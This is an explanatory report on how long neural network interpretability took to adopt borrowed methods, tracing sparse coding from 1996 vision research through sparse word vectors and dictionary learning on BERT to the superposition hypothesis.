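# How long neural network interpretability took to adopt methods from other fields, and why

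## How a delay is measured and what could explain it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically from examples. Its designers therefore know how the network learned but not what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from this gap.

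Several of the main tools for neural network interpretability came from other fields. Sparse coding, which describes each data point as a sum of a few elements from a learned set, came from visual neuroscience. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar, came from brain imaging. Each is a borrowed method, meaning a technique that appeared in another field before anyone used it to study the inside of neural networks. The delays lasted years and sometimes decades. Their length depends on the starting date chosen, and their cause is harder to establish than their length.

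### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 numbers for every input, which researchers often treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. They can record all of these numbers. They can also overwrite any of them and see how the output changes, which neuroscientists can do only crudely in a living brain.

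The simplest hope was that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates strongly at the word "blue" and barely at all elsewhere, and that shifts the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes its activation. Many neurons instead respond strongly to inputs that look unrelated to people, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Under the survey's definition, a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and changing that activation affects the network's behaviour with respect to both.

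Neurons can seem easier or harder to interpret depending on which inputs a researcher examines. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with the units of transcoders, which are small networks trained to reproduce the computation of one layer with only a few units active at a time. On the inputs that activated them most strongly, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder units. When the sample covered the whole range of activations, the neurons' interpretability scores fell noticeably, and a neuron's inputs formed several coherent clusters. A researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly could therefore miss the difficulty that a borrowed method might solve.

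Researchers who give up on single neurons usually turn to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and many papers identify it with a direction v in the space of activations. The sum v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ, where the aᵢ are the activations, measures roughly how strongly the property is present. A single neuron is the special case where v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers mean by "feature": individual neurons, directions, the elements learned by a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units), and components of circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular task. The search for features goes back to the 1980s if neurons count, but only to the 2020s if the word is used in the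 sparse autoencoder sense.

### Counting the years

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published their work on sparse coding of natural images in 1996, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied the technique to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. But transformers date only from 2017, and BERT, an early and much-studied transformer from Google, from 2018. Hence two answers to the question of how long the tool lay unused:

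raw delay = 2021 − 1996 = 25 years; adjusted delay = 2021 − 2018 = 3 years

The raw delay runs from the method's publication to its first documented use on the internals of neural networks. The adjusted delay starts once both the method and the relevant kind of network or problem existed.

The adjusted figure depends on what counts as "the kind of network". People were studying the internals of neural networks before sparse coding appeared in 1996. Barez and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations in which neurons encode interpretable features. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding the main directions of variation in data, to study the internal states of a small recurrent network, one that reads a sentence word by word. If any trained network counts, the later of the two dates is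 1996 and the adjusted delay is the full 25 years. Counting from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier whose filters Zeiler and Fergus visualised two years later, gives nine years. Even with BERT, the delay is two years if the count starts from its conference paper, which appeared in 2019. BERT's date suits the question of why nobody had applied sparse coding to transformer language models, but not the question of why interpretability as a whole went without sparse coding for so long.

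The raw and adjusted delays can differ greatly, as Elman's study shows. Karl Pearson introduced principal component analysis in 1901. If Elman's study was the first to apply it to a network's internals, the raw delay was 90 years. The adjusted delay was one year, because Elman had introduced his recurrent network in 1990.

Economists met the same difficulty with hybrid corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of the seed across the United States and described each by its origin (when the spread began), its slope (how fast it went) and its ceiling (where it levelled off). The breeding technique went back at least to 1918, yet parts of Alabama and Georgia did not plant even a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids until after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained that southern farmers had been waiting for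 suitable seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. He therefore rejected the reading that these farmers were thirty years late. Similarly, an algorithm built for small patches of photographs may need further development before it can be used on the activations of a language model.

Just as Griliches separated origin from slope, this report separates first use (the first published application to neural networks) from wide use (the later point at which many groups work with the method). *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, reports that promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 led to a rush of follow-up work, and lists about ten examples from the following year. By that account, two or three years passed between the first use of sparse autoencoders on a transformer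 and their wide use. The boundary is imprecise because research methods have no equivalent of acreage, which Griliches used to set his threshold at 10 per cent. He could also check that threshold against local yield tests, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

First use is also hard to date because research databases do not list blog and forum posts, a problem Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) met when they tried to count the literature for *Unboxing the Black Box*. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most work by the community that calls itself mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. The indexed literature therefore gives only the latest possible date of first use.

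### Four explanations

The most obvious explanation for a delay is that interpretability researchers did not know the method existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history makes this easy to believe. It describes two communities that studied the insides of language models, one rooted in natural language processing and the other drawn largely from people worried about AI risk. Many in the older community did not know that the newer one was developing outside the usual journals, and once they encountered it, they complained that it kept reinventing existing tools. If two groups studying the same subject knew so little about each other's work, interpretability researchers could easily have been unaware of methods from epidemiology.

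People can also know a method, or have it within easy reach, without seeing that their own problem has the same structure as the problems it already solves. Psychologists' experiments on analogy suggest that this kind of unrecognised match is common. Or there may have been a missing precondition, meaning that the method could not yet work because researchers lacked the necessary computing power, data, suitable networks or algorithm.

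The remaining possible explanation is that researchers expected little gain from another method, because simpler tools seemed to do the same job and importing a new one seemed not worth the effort. Griliches made this kind of explanation famous. Hybrid corn outyielded older varieties by about 15 to 20 per cent nearly everywhere, so farmers on rich land gained more bushels per acre than farmers on poor land, and regions with high yields switched faster. He argued that farmers had a stronger incentive to switch when the gain was larger, and that they also noticed it sooner.

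Each explanation leads one to expect different traces.

| Explanation | Citations before first use | Training of the first users | Earlier attempts | Spread after first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | Interpretability papers do not mention the method | They come from the source field, or work with someone who does | None, apart from independent reinventions | Fast once a widely read paper appears |
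| Unrecognised match | Papers cite the method for other purposes | Some people knew both fields for years and did nothing | None on this problem | Fast once someone states the match |
| Missing precondition | Papers name the method together with the obstacle | Makes little difference | Attempts fail or stay at toy scale | Begins when the obstacle falls, often in several groups at once |
| Small expected gain | Papers mention the method beside a simpler rival | Experts in the method choose the simpler tool | Attempts succeed and few people follow them up | Slow until a result shows a larger gain |

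Fast spread is weak evidence because it fits three of the four rows. Earlier attempts are more informative. A failed attempt shows that somebody knew the method and saw the match, so the most likely obstacle was a missing precondition. A successful attempt that nobody followed up suggests a small expected gain, although it may also mean that few people read it. Independent reinvention is also informative, because whoever reinvents a tool understood the structure of the problem and lacked only the knowledge that a solution existed.

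Different explanations can also apply to different parts of a single delay. In the sparse coding example, 22 of the 25 years passed before BERT existed, so for work on that model a missing precondition fully explains those years. The other three need a different explanation. In the same year, one group may never have heard of a method while another knows it and is unimpressed. One cause can also lead to another, because researchers who expect little from outside methods do not look for them and so remain unaware of the good ones.

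Economists disagree about what drove the adoption of hybrid corn, even with county-level acreage and decades of yield records. The economic historian Richard Sutch, in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes the profit explanation for the early years. He argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage in 1936, and credits the first wave of adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Wallace, who had founded the leading seed company and still held a stake in it. He attributes later adoption to the droughts of the mid-1930s. For a research method, the evidence is often only a handful of papers, which will seldom be enough to settle the cause of a delay.

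Some delay needs no special explanation. *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) finds that papers drawing on a wide mix of fields reach their citation peak later than more conventional papers. The study covers only the ten years after publication, so it offers a rough comparison for a delay of three years but not for one of 25.

### Evidence and missing cases

Historians of the field can draw on citations in papers, authors' own accounts of how they came to a method, and traces of abandoned work.

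Citations are the easiest evidence to collect and to misread. A reference to a 1996 paper proves that the citing authors knew of it when they published, but not that it gave them the idea, since they may have found it while writing up or added it because a reviewer asked. Citations can also credit the wrong source. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular guide credits activation patching, a technique for copying activations from one run of a network into another, to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. A work can also be cited without being used. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports a finding by Mosbach and colleagues that most citations of interpretability papers do not credit those papers with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

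A lack of citations between research areas can also be evidence, if we can estimate how many to expect. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (Cunningham and Greene, 2024) used citation links to group papers on explainable AI, a wider field that includes interpretability, into research areas. It then estimated how much citation to expect between two areas from the similarity of their texts and their neighbours in the network, and called a large shortfall a knowledge gap. It found such gaps between related areas, and only limited transfer from foundational topics to current ones. Researchers who did not know the older work would produce this pattern, but so would researchers who knew it and saw no use for it, so the citation network alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

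Authors' own accounts are more direct evidence of how a method reached the field, but people write them afterwards, when the method's fit to the problem looks obvious. Abandoned attempts would be the most useful evidence, but they are the scarcest because researchers rarely publish failed experiments.

The choice of cases introduces a further bias. Studies of adoption delays naturally start from methods that interpretability did adopt, which tends to make delays look too short. Suppose that ten useful techniques appeared in 1996 and that interpretability researchers took up three of them, after 5, 15 and 25 years. The average delay among the three is 15 years. The other seven have now waited 30 years, so the median for all ten is at least 30. Leaving out the unadopted methods also distorts the search for causes. Every adopted method eventually looked worth using, so earlier indifference to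 it seems like an oversight, while the methods that researchers examined and sensibly declined are missing from the sample. The choice of cases could also make delays look too long, because a 25-year gap attracts more attention than a two-year one.

Some of the missing cases may be easy to find. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) recommend using methods from neuroscience in interpretability, and methods from interpretability in neuroscience. If nobody has yet tried one of these neuroscience methods on a neural network, its delay has a start date but no end date.

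## Sparse coding from vision research to the first uses on language models, 1996 to 2021

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. In mammals, visual signals first reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, which contains neurons called simple cells. Each simple cell responds to light in a small part of the visual field, prefers edges at a particular angle, and is sensitive to detail of a particular size. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether all three properties could follow from a single principle applied to natural scenes. Several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images to try to produce units like simple cells, but none had obtained a complete set of units with all three properties.

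Principal component analysis, the technique Elman had used on his network in 1991, was one of the approaches that failed. It requires its directions to be at right angles to each other. On patches of photographs, it produces patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them do not resemble the receptive field of any known cell. Olshausen and Field argued that it failed because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which cannot describe a line or an edge.

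They conjectured instead that images have a sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large stock are enough for any one image. They wrote an image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, now usually called the dictionary, with coefficients aᵢ that change from patch to patch. The aim is to make the following cost as small as possible:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

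The first term measures, over all the pixels, how badly the weighted sum reconstructs the patch. The second penalizes having many coefficients active at once. The number λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser description, and σ is a scaling constant. For the function S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), with similar results.

Neither the coefficients nor the dictionary is known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E for each patch. It then adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the average E over many patches, and repeats the two steps until the dictionary stops changing.

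Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images that they had built from known components, and it recovered those components. They then ran it on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest, with 192 dictionary elements that started as random noise. After about 400,000 patch presentations, nearly all the elements had become small, oriented edge detectors at various scales. These were qualitatively similar to simple cells, but the quantitative match was rougher. For example, the learned elements were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with a ratio of about 2 in simple cells. Olshausen and Field also listed what the model did not explain, including why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement.

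### How a sparsity penalty chooses between descriptions

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) turned to dictionaries with more elements than the data has effective dimensions. Such an overcomplete dictionary can describe the same data point in many ways, and the sparsity penalty selects one. Overcomplete dictionaries later mattered for neural networks because a layer may represent more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

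Suppose that a layer has two neurons but represents three features, along three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A researcher records the activation (−1, √3) and wants to know which features produced it. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t of each does not change the total. The coefficients (t, 2 + t, t) therefore reproduce the activation exactly for every value of t, and the researcher cannot choose among them by reconstruction error alone.

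| t | Coefficients of d₁, d₂, d₃ | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2, 0, −2) | 4 | 8 |
| −2/3 | (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3) | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | (1, 3, 1) | 5 | 11 |

The sum of absolute values, 2|t| + |2 + t|, is smallest at t = 0, where it equals 2, so the penalty selects the description with a single active feature, d₂. A penalty on squares would have selected t = −2/3, with all three features active. In practice the method also gives up a little accuracy for a smaller penalty. With S as the absolute value, σ = 1 and λ = 0.2, the coefficient of d₂ is 1.9 instead of 2.

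The answer depends on the assumption that few features are active at a time. If the network had combined all three directions with coefficients (1, 3, 1), the method would still report d₂ alone. The example also assumes the three directions are known. Dictionary learning has to find them, which requires many activations that reuse them in different combinations.

### Sparse word vectors

Researchers in natural language processing applied sparse coding well before 2021, but to word vectors rather than the layers of a deep network. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Word2vec, a shallow neural network from 2013, made word vectors popular. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers in a word vector.

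*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) converted four existing sets of word vectors, including some made with word2vec's method, into longer and sparser ones. Vectors of 300 numbers became vectors of 3,000, more than 90 per cent of them zeros. The method minimised squared reconstruction error plus the sum of the absolute values of the new vectors' entries, with a small extra term that kept the dictionary elements from growing. The paper cited Olshausen and Field (1997) for the idea of an overcomplete representation and credited Murphy and colleagues (2012) with evidence that sparsity makes the dimensions of word vectors easier to interpret. Murphy's vectors came from a table of word co-occurrences, so that earlier work does not count as using sparse coding on the inside of a neural network.

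The sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher on average than the originals across seven language tasks. To test interpretability, Faruqui and colleagues asked three judges to pick the odd word out of sets of five. Four of the words ranked highest on one dimension of the vectors, and the fifth came from the lower half of the ranking. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the odd word is "identity". The judges found the odd word 57 per cent of the time with the original vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. The main purpose, however, was to supply better inputs to language software, and nobody was yet using sparse coding to find out what a network had learned.

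In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. The vector for "tie", for instance, combines vectors for an article of clothing, a drawn match and a physical act. They derived the weights from a simplified model of how text is generated, in which each sense's weight equals its share of the word's occurrences. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and training vectors for them. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between predicted and trained vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even with about 90 per cent of the vocabulary merged.

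Arora and colleagues pointed out that infinitely many sums give the same vector for "tie", as the worked example illustrates, so knowing that the vector is a sum is not enough to identify its components. They therefore decomposed all words at once with a shared dictionary, so that the clothing sense of "tie" has to use the same element as "blouse" and "trousers". They remarked that this was "just *sparse coding*", useful in neuroscience, and cited Olshausen and Field. The resulting dictionary had about 2,000 "atoms of discourse", and each word used at most five of them.

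About 100 of the atoms looked meaningless, and the last one or two atoms assigned to a word were often wrong. In one test, the method had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20 that also included senses of other words. Of the senses it picked, 65 per cent were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the true ones. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English performed similarly.

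In SPINE (2018), Subramanian and colleagues used a small autoencoder to produce sparse word vectors, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models. *xSense* (2018) used a similar encoder to separate the senses of a word, and noted that its decoder weights play the same role as Arora's atoms. *Word Equations* (2020) required the dimensions to be interpretable from the start, and found that this raised reconstruction error only slightly compared with Faruqui's vectors.

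### From word vectors to deep networks

Gabriel Goh's blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016) extended sparse coding to deep networks. Goh studied networks made of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into an output. Others had noticed that some directions in these vectors had a meaning. For example, averaging the vectors of smiling faces gave a "smile vector" that would add a smile to another face. Goh reasoned that the whole vector might therefore be just a sum of a few such directions. He noted that Arora and colleagues had found this structure in word2vec, and proposed looking for it in deep networks by recording the vectors for the training data and running dictionary learning on them.

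He tried this on two existing networks. For an autoencoder trained on photographs of celebrities, the dictionary contained elements for head angle, facial hair, lighting and expression. Adding one of these elements to another face's vector changed the picture accordingly, so the elements affected the network's output and didn't just label groups of similar faces.

The method exposed a fault in the other network, which wrote captions for images. One photograph showed a keyboard and some Lego figures, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. Goh's decomposition contained an element for keyboards and another for skateboarders. The encoder had represented the figures, though incorrectly, and the decoder had left them out. Goh could see this from the vector itself, which is the kind of explanation people now want from interpretability.

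The post ended with open questions, including whether sparse structure exists at every layer or only at the bottleneck between an encoder and a decoder. Its evidence is limited because Goh chose the examples himself and did not compare his elements with those from any other decomposition. But the post contained the hypothesis, the method and a test by intervention seven years before interpretability researchers widely adopted them.

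In 2019 Olshausen and his co-authors applied sparse coding to word vectors. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cited both his papers with Field and the work of Faruqui, Subramanian and Arora. Earlier sparse codings of word vectors had either reduced coefficients to zeros and ones or fixed the number of active elements. Zhang and colleagues let both vary, because words differ in how many components they have and how strong each one is. They could name more than 90 per cent of the resulting "word factors". The vector for "apple" split into technology, fruit, dessert and organism. The vector for "China" included a factor for crockery, because the training text did not distinguish capital letters from lower case. Adding the vehicle factor to the vector for "hospital" gave a vector whose nearest word was "ambulance".

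### Dictionary learning on BERT

Word vectors of this kind are the same in every sentence, but a transformer computes a new vector for each word at each layer, based on the surrounding text. Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied the method to transformer vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). Chen had also worked on the word vector paper, and LeCun was then at Facebook AI Research and New York University.

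They criticized probing, then a standard way of studying language models. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict a known property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe confirms that the information is present. But probing can only find properties that somebody thought to look for, while dictionary learning doesn't need a list of properties in advance.

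Yun and colleagues took a 12-layer version of BERT, left its weights unchanged, and collected the 768 activations for each word at each layer. A transformer layer adds its output to what it received from the layer below, so the contributions of lower layers persist further up. For this reason they fitted one dictionary to all layers together. Each activation vector x was to equal a sum of dictionary elements, which they called transformer factors, plus a small error:

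x = Φα + ε, with every coefficient in α at least zero

The columns of the matrix Φ are the factors. As in 1996, the fitting alternated between the coefficients and the dictionary. With the dictionary fixed, FISTA, a fast algorithm from 2009, found the coefficients for a batch of 200 vectors, and a single step then updated the dictionary. Common words such as "the" received less weight so that they would not dominate. The fitting took 200,000 steps, or about two days on one consumer graphics card. It used 40 million vector presentations, a hundred times as many as the 1996 experiment, and the vectors were three times as long.

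To see where in the network a factor arises, they averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer and plotted the averages from the bottom layer to the top. They then read the text around the words that activated each factor most, and on this basis sorted the factors into three levels.

The lowest level consisted of factors for single word senses, which peaked in early layers. One responded to "left" as a verb meaning "departed". At the input, its strongest examples mixed this sense with left wings and left hands. By layer 2 most of them had the verb sense, and by layer 4 all did. Yun and colleagues checked this against texts that linguists had annotated by hand. A simple classifier using only this factor's coefficient at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent. A version of BERT trained for part-of-speech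 tagging scored 96.3. The comparison somewhat favours the factor, because the simple classifier had to handle only one word and the tagger had to handle all of them.

The middle level consisted of patterns within a sentence. One factor responded to measurements that a text repeats in other units, such as inches followed by centimetres in brackets. None of its 200 strongest examples fitted this description at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10. Researchers would be unlikely to design a probe for this pattern, so the factor is good evidence that the method finds things that probing would miss. Another factor responded to strings of adjectives. Its coefficient was 9.5 on a phrase from a music review, 9.2 when the researchers substituted similar adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic", and 0 on an unrelated sentence.

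The highest level covered long stretches of text. One factor responded to repetition in a passage, whatever the repeated words were, and another to the opening lines of a biography. The authors could not tell this level from the middle one by the layer curves, so they sorted the two by hand, using a method that masks words at random and estimates how much each word contributes to help them.

The evidence for all three levels comes mainly from the inputs that activate a factor most strongly, and such inputs can make even ordinary neurons look easy to interpret. Yun and colleagues reported, however, that individual BERT dimensions were not meaningful when examined in the same way. They did not change a factor and observe the effect on BERT's predictions, a test Goh had done with faces. Their paper therefore showed that BERT's activations contain recognisable components, but not whether BERT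 uses them.

### What Olshausen's involvement says about awareness

Olshausen, one of the inventors of sparse coding, helped apply it to BERT, so lack of awareness cannot explain why this group waited until 2021. It could still explain why nobody else had done the work. If interpretability researchers had never heard of sparse coding, we would expect someone from the field it came from to introduce it, as Olshausen did.

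The earlier papers don't fit this explanation well. Faruqui was a language researcher and Arora a theoretical computer scientist. Both cited Olshausen and Field and saw that word vectors had the structure sparse coding needed, more than three years before Olshausen published on the subject. Goh came to the idea through Arora. By 2015, researchers working on neural representations of language could find sparse coding in their own literature.

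Vision research and neural network research were not far apart in 1996 either. Olshausen and Field described their algorithm as one that a network of simple units could carry out, and they cited work by Geoffrey Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, both leading neural network researchers. These citations show some contact between the fields, though they don't prove that neural network researchers read the paper.

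The dates point to a different explanation for most of the delay.

| Kind of representation | Existed from | Early use of sparse coding | Years since 1996 | Years since it existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec vectors | 2013 | Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | 19 | 2 |
| Variational autoencoders (the type in Goh's face experiment) | 2013 | Goh, 2016 | 20 | 3 |
| BERT | 2018 | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | 25 | 3 |

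The raw delay is therefore about 19 or 20 years for neural networks in general, and 25 years only for transformers. In each case, somebody tried sparse coding within two or three years of the new kind of representation appearing. We would expect that timing if the missing precondition was a network whose internal vectors seemed worth decomposing. The evidence is not conclusive, because small networks with internal vectors existed in the 1990s, and these dates don't explain why nobody decomposed those. Perhaps a network with a few dozen hidden units gave people little reason to want a dictionary.

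The three-year delay after BERT is short enough to need little explanation. Olshausen's group spent part of it applying sparse coding to word vectors, a simpler case on which they could develop the method. As an inventor of sparse coding, Olshausen also had more reason than other researchers to expect it to work, so his willingness to try it is weak evidence of how promising it looked to them.

### Why the method did not spread at once

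Researchers began to use dictionary learning widely on transformers only after 2023, although a first application had been public since March 2021 and took few resources to repeat. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a division between two research communities, which explains part of the delay.

By 2021 the older interpretability community, which came from natural language processing, had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, and a track at the field's main conference. The newer community took its name from "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah introduced in 2020 for work on image classifiers. His group moved from images to language during 2021, so the people who would later make dictionary learning popular had barely started on language models when Yun's paper appeared. Many newcomers also learned the subject from guides whose reading lists on language models began in 2021 or 2022, so they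 wouldn't have come across the earlier papers on word vectors there. Even before that, machine learning researchers paid more attention to vision than to language. At one of the largest machine learning conferences in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the language conferences.

Yet some people in the newer community did know of the idea. Goh had run dictionary learning on the vectors of deep networks four years before he co-wrote the 2020 article that opened Olah's series on circuits. In 2023, when researchers from this community announced their results in the forum post *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, a reader asked whether they had searched the academic literature. One of the researchers replied that he had, with a focus on sparse coding, and had found little "beyond Yun et al's work". He admitted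 a gap in his knowledge of the papers the reader had listed, most of which were about training networks to be sparse. So Yun's paper had reached this community by then, but much of the older work on word vectors apparently had not.

A division between communities also cannot explain why language-processing researchers did so little with the method themselves. They had the word vector papers and BERT, and they published in the same places. Saphra and Wiegreffe call sparse encoding a "longstanding interest" of this community and list seven studies from 2018 to 2023, though not Yun's paper. The interest never became a main line of research.

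The more likely reason here is that researchers expected to gain little from dictionary learning. Many of them wanted to know whether networks had learned categories from linguistics, such as nouns or grammatical dependencies. A probe tests for these directly, while dictionary learning produces a long list of factors that somebody has to read and name. The older community had also become wary of findings without controls. Critics had shown that some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and researchers increasingly asked for proof that a network uses the information a probe finds. Yun and colleagues presented their method as a visualisation tool, with no random network for comparison and no intervention on BERT, so a sceptical reader in 2021 could have found the factors appealing but seen no reason to change methods.

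Sparse coding also inherited some of the doubts about word vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that enthusiasm for analysing word vectors had faded, partly because critics found that many of the vectors' interesting properties had little bearing on how well models performed, and that their geometry reflected word frequency more than meaning. Zhang and colleagues had seen some influence of word frequency in their dictionary, where some of the factors they could not name just grouped rare words together.

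## How the superposition hypothesis led to sparse autoencoders

In 2021, researchers who studied language models could have used dictionary learning, but they had no strong reason to prefer it to probing. They got one from research into why so many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues had proposed the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of activations. If so, each neuron contributes to several features and therefore responds to unrelated inputs.

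Olah later moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, where he and his co-authors set out to show that superposition occurs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) used networks small enough to inspect completely, and artificial data whose features the researchers had chosen.

### Why sparse features can share a dimension

Each artificial input is a list of n numbers, x₁ … xₙ, and each number is the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct the original:

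h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one feature and drop the other, or it can store both with opposite signs, W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If it stores both, the input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and outputs of 0.8 and −0.8 before the ReLU. The ReLU turns the second output into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect, as it is for (0, 0.8). The scheme fails only when both features are active. For example, the input (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2 and a reconstruction of (0.2, 0).

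Whether sharing helps therefore depends on how often the features occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. If the network drops one feature, its best guess is that feature's average value, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If the features share, errors occur only when both are active. Both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the expected squared error is p²/3.

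| Probability that a feature is active | Error if the network drops one feature | Error if the features share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is the better choice once p falls below 4/7, and for rare features it is better by a wide margin.

The ReLU is essential here, because without it the −0.8 would remain as an error. For networks without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on how such networks learn. The error is roughly

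Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing a feature makes the first sum smaller, and overlap between directions makes the second larger. In such a network it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions, so training keeps the most important ones, much as principal component analysis would. With a ReLU, overlap between directions that point away from each other costs nothing as long as only one feature is active.

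Larger toy networks behaved the same way. A network with five features and two dimensions, trained on dense data, stored only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Three equally important and equally sparse features fit best as an equilateral triangle, with the same three directions, 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier worked example of sparse coding.

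Toy networks could also compute with features in superposition. Computing the absolute value of one feature exactly takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can do this for at most 20 features. When the features were sparse, a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 20. At the highest sparsity, every neuron was polysemantic.

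These experiments show that superposition works well for a network whose inputs contain many sparse features. Elhage and colleagues had built the sparsity into the data, so they could not show that language models meet the same condition. They thought superposition would probably occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the pentagons and triangles.

### A standard problem with a large bill

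Elhage and colleagues saw two main ways to deal with superposition, which could also be combined. One was to train models without it, and the other was to find the directions that features occupy in an ordinary model after training. They wrote that the second option "appears to be a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". Yun and colleagues had solved the same problem for BERT the year before, using different notation.

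*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, described the match between superposition and sparse coding, and also an obstacle to using it. For a large language model, the recorded activations might form a table with millions of columns, one per neuron, and billions of rows, one per input. The dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the number of neurons. The paper called this a "*massive*" sparse coding problem and noted that AI companies had set up their systems for a different kind of computation. If a field is slow to adopt a method because a precondition is missing, we would expect to find papers that name both the method and the obstacle, as this one does.

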